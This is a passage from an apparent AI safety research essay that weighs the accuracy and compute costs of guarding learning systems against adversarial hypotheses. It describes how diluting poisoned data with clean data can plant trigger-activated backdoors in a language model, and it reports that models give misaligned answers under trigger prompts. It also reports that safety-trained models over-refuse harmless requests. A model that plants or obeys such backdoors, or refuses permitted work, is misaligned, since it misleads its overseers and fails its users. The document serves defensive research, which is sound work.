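| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points (41 classifiers) |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points (9) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points (10) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points (30) |

Undefended classifiers usually get close to zero accuracy under attacks of this strength, so the protection is substantial. In the largest group, the accuracy loss ranges from 2.2 to 15.8 points among exact matches. The figures come from separate published training runs, so these comparisons don't hold compute or training data equal.

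The ten most robust classifiers in that group average 93.65 percent on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind. The smallest gap was 4.27 points, for a system that combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one. This resembles limiting regret relative to a trusted predictor, and it suggests that a designer need not choose one or the other for every input.

I wouldn't use these percentages to estimate how much accuracy a learner loses by guarding against adversarial hypotheses. Adversarial training lowers accuracy because it makes the classifier stop using informative but fragile features, whereas the penalties and queries in earlier sections restrict hypotheses without changing the features. Developers can also generate the attack during training by searching for the worst small change to each image, but nobody knows how to run the equivalent search for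 a hypothesis that has never erred.

### Worst-off groups and ensembles

Another common guard is to divide the training data into groups and train the network to minimise its loss on the group where it does worst. This is the Gamma-minimax rule with the groups as the allowed distributions. *CTC-DRO* (2025) applies the idea to speech recognition in different languages. It describes the standard method as alternating between raising the weights of groups with high losses and updating the network on the reweighted data.

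The method helps only if some group has a high loss. A network large enough to fit every training example has a loss near zero on all of them, so reweighting changes little unless the designer also limits how closely the network fits. An adversarial hypothesis has also predicted well for every group so far, so reweighting does little to counter it.

One practical version of querying when hypotheses disagree is to train an ensemble of networks that abstains when its members disagree. Accuracy on the answered questions is a misleading measure of this method's cost. Suppose one network gets 95 percent of all questions right, while an ensemble answers only the easiest 90 percent and gets 98 percent of those right. The ensemble has correctly answered only about 88 percent of all the questions, and someone still has to handle the 10 percent it declined. Training five networks also takes five times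 as much compute as training one, so the fair comparison is with a single larger network. Networks that share a training process may also share an adversarial tendency, in which case they will agree on wrong answers and the ensemble will not abstain.

### Planted backdoors

Backdoors, which stay inactive until a trigger appears, behave much like adversarial hypotheses and are more practical to study because researchers can plant them. A natural defence is to dilute any poisoned data with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can create the backdoor it was meant to prevent.

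In the researchers' main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without the instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72 percent of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

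| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Rate with poisoned data only | Rate with clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | A prompt that asks for cheating on tests | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading other digits as a 7 | A white patch in the corner of the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

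Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so training can attribute the behaviour to either one, and it mostly attributes it to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves only the trigger to explain it. If the clean examples are of exactly the same kind, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

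1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n)),

where p and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, this share rises from 3 percent to 76 percent when 100,000 clean examples join 5,000 poisoned ones.

The third row of the table covers inoculation prompting, a guard that developers use deliberately. They attach an explicit request for bad behaviour to the bad training examples, so that the model won't misbehave without the request. Under a normal prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers about as often as the untrained model. But the request itself triggered misaligned answers, and a similar prompt that the model had never seen did so to a lesser extent. Tests that used only normal prompts would have missed both effects.

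Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where each training example came from, but have not tested this. Their experiments measure how often the hidden behaviour appears, not how well the models do ordinary work, so they don't show how much any defence would reduce accuracy. Poison can also worsen a model's ordinary performance. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a language model's perplexity on clean text, a measure based on log loss, rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share of its training data. A guarded network might therefore beat an unguarded one simply because the poison damaged the unguarded one, so a tester also needs a third network trained only on clean data.

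### More data and larger networks

Larger networks tolerate some kinds of change better, even without a guard. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) shows that the shift in task distribution a simplified transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. In simulations, increasing the capacity 256 times raised the tolerated shift about 12 times, compared with the 16 times expected in theory. The number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows with the square of the shift's size.

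In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked 36 image models with altered images and found that model size also mattered more than training data. On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 3.2 percent with ten times as much data and by 13.4 percent with a tenfold increase in model size.

Neither study compares guarded and unguarded networks at each size, so neither shows whether a guard reduces accuracy less as networks grow. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that for one family of classification tasks, ordinary training never reaches the best possible robustness, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Backdoors don't reliably fade with scale either. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents were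 enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on.

### A direct test

A direct test could train a small transformer to predict binary sequences from a sampler with known weights. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trained transformers on sequences whose rule changes at an unknown point, then compared the transformers with ideal predictors. Combining the two methods would provide most of what the test needs.

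The prior weights in the sequence case are too small to use directly, because a task with weight 2⁻²⁰ would appear only about once in a million training sequences. The tester could instead choose one target task, give it a weight of 0.1 percent, and give planted copies of it a total of 0.8 percent. The copies would follow the target's rule until a marker appeared, then reverse it. This keeps ε/δ at 8 but provides about 1,000 target sequences and 8,000 planted ones per million.

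Some ordinary tasks should also reverse after the marker, for legitimate reasons, because otherwise a guard that taught the network to ignore the marker would look perfect. Suppose that 5 percent of ordinary tasks reverse, and that the right symbol always has a probability of 0.9. A network that ignored the marker would lose an extra 2.5 bits per round on those tasks after the marker appeared, or about 0.13 bits per round averaged over all ordinary tasks.

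The tester would then train three kinds of network with equal compute: one on the contaminated sampler without a guard, one on the same sampler with a guard, and one on a sampler without the planted copies. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (Qiu and Luedtke, 2020) trains networks to follow the Gamma-minimax rule, and the tester could adapt its method for a worst-case guard. Each kind of network needs several training runs from different random starting values, because two runs of the same method can differ by more than the guard's effect.

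Before testing any guard, the tester should check that the unguarded network has learned the planted copies. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) describes earlier work in which transformers trained on a few regression tasks followed the prior over exactly those tasks, while transformers trained on many behaved as if the prior covered a wider family. A network that generalizes in this second way might not learn the planted copies. The tester can check this by calculating the correct prediction from the sampler's known weights. Once the earlier symbols have ruled out everything except the target and its copies, the exact mixture gives the target's next symbol a probability of 0.19 after the marker. If a network still gives it 0.9, the network has not learned the attack, and its apparent safety would not be evidence about the guard.

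The loss of accuracy is the guarded network's log loss on ordinary tasks minus the unguarded network's, reported separately for tasks with and without the marker. The protection is the difference between the two networks' log losses on the target task just after the marker. If the guard can abstain, the tester should also count how often it abstains. Someone other than the guard's designer should choose a second set of markers and keep them secret until training is over, since the designer would not know a real adversarial hypothesis's trigger in advance.

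Even then, the planted copies would have no aims and could not choose when to act, so the test would measure the loss of accuracy more reliably than the protection. The tester could repeat it with several network sizes and with ratios from 1/8 to 64 to see whether the losses follow the formulas for ideal learners. A ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ is not feasible because the target task would never appear in training.

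## Judging whether the cost makes a guarded system uncompetitive

Whether a developer would use a guard depends on how the resulting loss of accuracy compares with the developer's lead over rivals. Some losses become negligible as a system makes more predictions, but others stay the same for every prediction.

### How each cost grows with use

| Type of cost | Example | Over 10,000 rounds | Over a million rounds |
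|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of bits | A 10-bit penalty on the true hypothesis | 0.001 bits per round | 0.00001 bits per round |
| Loss on every disputed round | The worst-case rule when ε/δ is at least 1 and every round is disputed | 1 bit per round | 1 bit per round |
| Queries | Kosoy's rule in the sequence case | At most 0.33% of rounds | At most 0.0033% of rounds |
| Multiple of computing cost | Running 100 hypotheses instead of one | 100 times | 100 times |

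Losing a fixed total number of bits is unlikely to decide a competition unless the learner loses them all on one critical prediction. Losing bits every time the leading hypotheses disagree could easily decide one, but the average loss depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on one round in a thousand and the learner loses one bit each time, the average loss is only 0.001 bits per round.

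Queries take human time. If a person's answer costs r times as much as a machine's prediction, and the learner queries on a share q of rounds, the guard multiplies the cost per round by 1 + qr. If r is 1,000, 33 queries in 10,000 rounds would more than quadruple the cost, and the 1.5 percent query rate in the travel agency experiment would multiply it by about 16.

The ratio r is also rising. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If wages stay about the same, the query rate must fall just as fast for a guard to stay equally affordable. In the 2021 thread under his forum post, Michael Cohen judged queries by the long-run percentage of rounds that need one, not by their total number. Kosoy's rule does well by that standard, because 33 queries in a million rounds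 would add only about 3 percent to the cost.

A multiple of computing cost never fades, so it can decide a competition by itself if it is large enough.

### Running many hypotheses at once

Kosoy's query rule requires a prediction from each hypothesis. Christiano objected that efficient learners probably run just one hypothesis most of the time, as a trained network does. To follow the rule, such a learner would have to run many networks, which Christiano expected to multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

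A simple model of training explains this factor. Suppose only the true and adversarial hypotheses still fit the data, and each training run picks one with probability equal to its posterior weight. If ε/δ is 8, each run has a one in nine chance of picking the true hypothesis. Nine runs have a 65 percent chance of picking it at least once, and a designer who wants a 99 percent chance needs 40 runs.

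*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, gives a similar estimate for a learner that answers only when all its hypotheses agree. Its estimate is a slowdown of about 10 times if a training method produces a safe system 10 percent of the time, and about 10,000 times if it does so 0.01 percent of the time. Reaching 99 percent confidence that at least one system is safe would take 44 runs in the first case and about 46,000 in the second. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but according to the post they are probably strongly correlated. If a method almost always or almost never produces a safe system, running it a hundred times adds little safety.

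As with queries, a factor of 8 might be acceptable, but a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ would not be. Kosoy questioned whether the learner would need to run so many hypotheses, since it only has to find the true one. An adversarial hypothesis is an efficient program, yet it somehow keeps track of both its own world and the world it is attacking. Christiano answered that the adversary's task is easier, because it can consider a short list of worlds while the learner has to search a very broad class. Nobody knew how to write a learner that does this search efficiently.

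Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting values, or training a second network to give the opposite answer to each prediction and comparing how easily the two networks learned. Kosoy also hoped for a theorem that if a learner finds one hypothesis, it will also find any hypothesis that the first one has found. An adversarial hypothesis has to work out the truth to imitate it, so the theorem would imply that a learner that finds the adversarial hypothesis also finds the true one. The computation needed might then be closer to double than to ε/δ times as much, but Kosoy had no proof.

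Developers can also reduce the compute needed for inference by using more in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can reduce inference compute about tenfold. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger system. But distilling a guarded ensemble into a single network would require a new training run, which could favour adversarial hypotheses again.

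### Matching the adversary's reasoning

Christiano proposed making the learner "epistemically competitive" with any adversary among its hypotheses, so that it finds every improvement the adversary finds. This was his alternative to writing a flawless prior.

For example, agents inside a hypothesis may realise that one decision in a thousand matters far more than the rest, and simulate only those decisions. This shortens their description of the data by about 10 bits and raises ε/δ from 8 to about 8,000. A learner that also realised this would give extra weight to the possibility that it faces one of the important decisions. The honest hypothesis would then gain the same 10 bits, and the ratio would return to 8.

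The designer then doesn't need to find every flaw in the prior in advance, but the learner has to reason as well as the cleverest agents it can represent. Christiano thought that a learner without this skill would have problems for other reasons anyway. If so, a developer would want the skill in order to keep up with rivals, and the work of building it would not be purely for safety.

Kosoy did not understand the proposal and asked for a reference, but was more optimistic about writing down a good enough prior. Christiano also pointed out that if an honest program can use any reasoning the agents use, as Cohen believed, the designer could use the simplest model and wouldn't need another guard. Cohen agreed, and said the guard was for the case where that view is wrong.

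### Imitators and systems that surpass people

A guarded imitator also has a disadvantage that computing power cannot remove. One commenter in the 2021 thread pointed out, and Cohen completely agreed, that an imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if another kind of AI can surpass people.

An imitator could still compete on work that a skilled person does well enough, since it may be faster and cheaper. For other work, participants in the thread discussed iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies of an imitator, a new imitator learns to copy the whole team, and the process repeats. The commenter worried that small errors would build up at each step. Kosoy thought the designer could compensate with a more cautious α, with limited downside. Cohen expected the error bounds to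 carry over from step to step but grow.

Cohen also separated prediction from planning. The guard protects predictions, and a planner can use those predictions to find actions that no person would have thought of. This removes the ceiling on performance, but also the assurance that the system will do only what a person might do. The planner would rely on predictions about actions for which the demonstrator provides no examples.

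### Converting a multiple into a delay

A guard that doubles computing cost sets a developer back by the time that better algorithms take to halve it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given point on it falls about sixfold each year. If a guard multiplies the cost by m and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

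delay in years = log m / log g.

| Multiple of cost | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 6× a year | Delay at 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 2.4 years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 63 years | 39 years | 18 years |

The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues based the sixfold figure on three families of Llama models, and their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold. Their central estimate is ninefold if they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

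The sixfold figure also measures training compute, whereas running several hypotheses mainly increases the cost of inference. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold yearly fall in inference prices to better algorithms, so the first column of the table is more suitable for such a guard. The prices customers pay fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, which also reflects cheaper hardware and competition. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cost is offset in 12 to 17 months.

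The delays in the table show when a guarded system could match what an unguarded one can do today on the same budget. The guarded developer's lag behind rivals is shorter if both keep buying more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with sixfold algorithmic gains, this is equivalent to 30 times more compute each year. At that rate, a guarded developer that needs twice as much compute for the same performance would be about two and a half months behind, and one that needs ten times as much would be about eight months behind.

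Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models were within about four months of one another at the frontier's usual rate of progress. The leading developer might therefore stay in the top ten if its costs doubled, but probably not if they rose tenfold.

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. This assumption fails for the largest multiple, 2¹⁰⁰, because a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train would have to be trained with less than one. Better algorithms alone could therefore never offset a 2¹⁰⁰-fold increase in computation, so the figure of 39 years is not a realistic estimate. The formula also doesn't apply to human queries, since better algorithms don't make people answer faster.

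### What safety training has cost

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call the resulting loss of capability a safety tax or alignment tax. Measurements of this tax are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a learner would lose by guarding against adversarial hypotheses, because safety training mostly targets harmful behaviour that testers can see.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's original training data, where they made up about 1 percent of the text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rewarded reasoning models for recognising harmful requests and for solving ordinary problems at the same time.

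| Work | Method | Average capability score | Change in unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Refusals with a long chain of reasoning | 63.4 to 56.3 | Harmful answers fell from 60% to 31% |
| Huang and colleagues | Short, direct refusals | 63.4 to 32.5 | Harmful answers fell from 60% to 1% |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents added throughout pretraining | 49 to 45 | Misaligned choices fell from 34% to 9% |
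| Sun and colleagues, 14-billion-parameter model | Combined rewards | 73.4 to 73.8 | Unsafe responses to jailbreak attempts fell from 44% to 0% |

At each training step, Sun and colleagues' method compares an update that would improve safety with one that would improve reasoning. If they conflict, it removes the part of the safety update that would make reasoning worse. Without this correction, their 7-billion-parameter model scored about 2.5 points lower on a mathematics benchmark and 1.2 points lower on a coding benchmark. Three older safety methods reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.8 to 9 points.

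The apparent half-point gain in the last row is too small to mean much, since one more correct answer on the 30-problem AIME mathematics test would raise the average by more than that. The method also lowered a 671-billion-parameter model's general knowledge score from 86.6 to 85.3.

Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of their four-point loss. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training reduced the loss to two points. In Ho and colleagues' model of benchmark scores, falling from 49 to 45 percent on a benchmark with their reference slope equals losing about three and a half months of frontier progress. On a steeper benchmark, the same fall would equal less lost progress.

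Capability scores can also miss much of the cost. One version of Sun and colleagues' method refused 48 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while the original model refused 5 percent. Further training on harmless requests reduced this to 22 percent, which customers would still notice. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found a similar pattern in 26 models asked about cultural knowledge. Safety training made them refuse sensitive questions more often but did not make the answers they did give less accurate. Among the 17 safety-trained models of known size, larger ones did not have a reliably smaller safety tax.

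Overall, the results suggest that better methods can greatly reduce the loss, though the models and tests differ too much to establish a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, similarly concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

### Claims for Bengio's Scientist AI

Some researchers expect cautious prediction not to reduce accuracy. In July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which describes a design called Scientist AI. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

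The argument starts from the idea that a predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating risks in a coordinated way across many answers. Training rewards accuracy and never rewards the effects of an answer, so it gives the predictor no reason to coordinate its errors. The paper proves that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

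The paper's claims about competitiveness are narrower than the announcement suggests. Its accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and in its analysis, competitive performance depends on separate assumptions. The argument gives good reason to think that honesty and accuracy don't conflict, but it doesn't show that Scientist AI would match a competing system trained with the same compute.

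The design could have other drawbacks. Developers would have to convert their training text into statements about who claimed what, and the predictor may average over several sampled explanations for each answer. They also could not reward the predictor for the real-world results of its answers. Any ability to act would come from separate software built around the predictor.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. The other system keeps its full abilities, and the guardrail adds a check on each action. If the check takes as much computation as the action, the total computation doubles, which is a delay of about five months at the sixfold rate. If it takes a tenth as much, the delay is less than three weeks. But a predictor that small might fail to predict the harm in a plan made by a much more capable agent, which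 is another form of Christiano's worry about epistemic competitiveness.

### Guarding only important decisions

A developer could reserve a compute-heavy guard for high-stakes decisions. If the guard multiplies the compute for a decision by m and applies to a share f of decisions, average compute per decision is multiplied by 1 + f(m − 1). A guard that needs a hundred times the compute roughly doubles the average if it covers 1 percent of decisions, and raises it by about 10 percent if it covers one in a thousand. The hypotheses can run in parallel, so guarded decisions need not take much longer.

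The formula covers only inference. If the guard needs 100 separately trained networks, the developer has to train them all, however rarely the guard is used. If an unguarded developer spends as much on training as on inference, adding this guard would multiply total cost by about 51, even if it covers only 1 percent of decisions. Using the guard rarely saves much more when it needs no extra networks, as when it follows a trusted predictor or asks a person.

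The developer also has to identify the important decisions. If the learner's own predictions determine which decisions are guarded, an adversarial hypothesis can make a dangerous decision look routine. A fixed rule, such as guarding every payment above a certain amount, is harder to manipulate but will miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Neither approach works well if the harm comes from many decisions that each seem unimportant.

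### Rules that bind all developers alike

If every developer has to use the same guard, none of them falls behind the others because of it, but the whole industry advances more slowly, and customers pay more or wait longer. A guard that would ruin a company using it alone might then be acceptable, but only if developers who don't follow the rule cannot catch up. Suppose the developers who follow the rule have 100 times as much compute as any who don't. A guard that requires ten times as much compute would reduce their advantage to tenfold, while one that requires a thousand times as much would put them behind.

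Better algorithms make such a rule harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a rule covers only training runs above some amount of compute, governments have to keep lowering the threshold. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a system that requires the full threshold today could be trained with less than half a percent of it in three years. Small, unmonitored groups of computers might eventually be enough to train such a system.

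Developers would also still compete under the rule, because each would benefit from using the weakest guard allowed. A rule that only required a guard would permit one as weak as the guard with α near 1 in the explosion experiment. Regulators would have to specify how cautious the guard must be, or test it against planted attacks that the developer has not seen.
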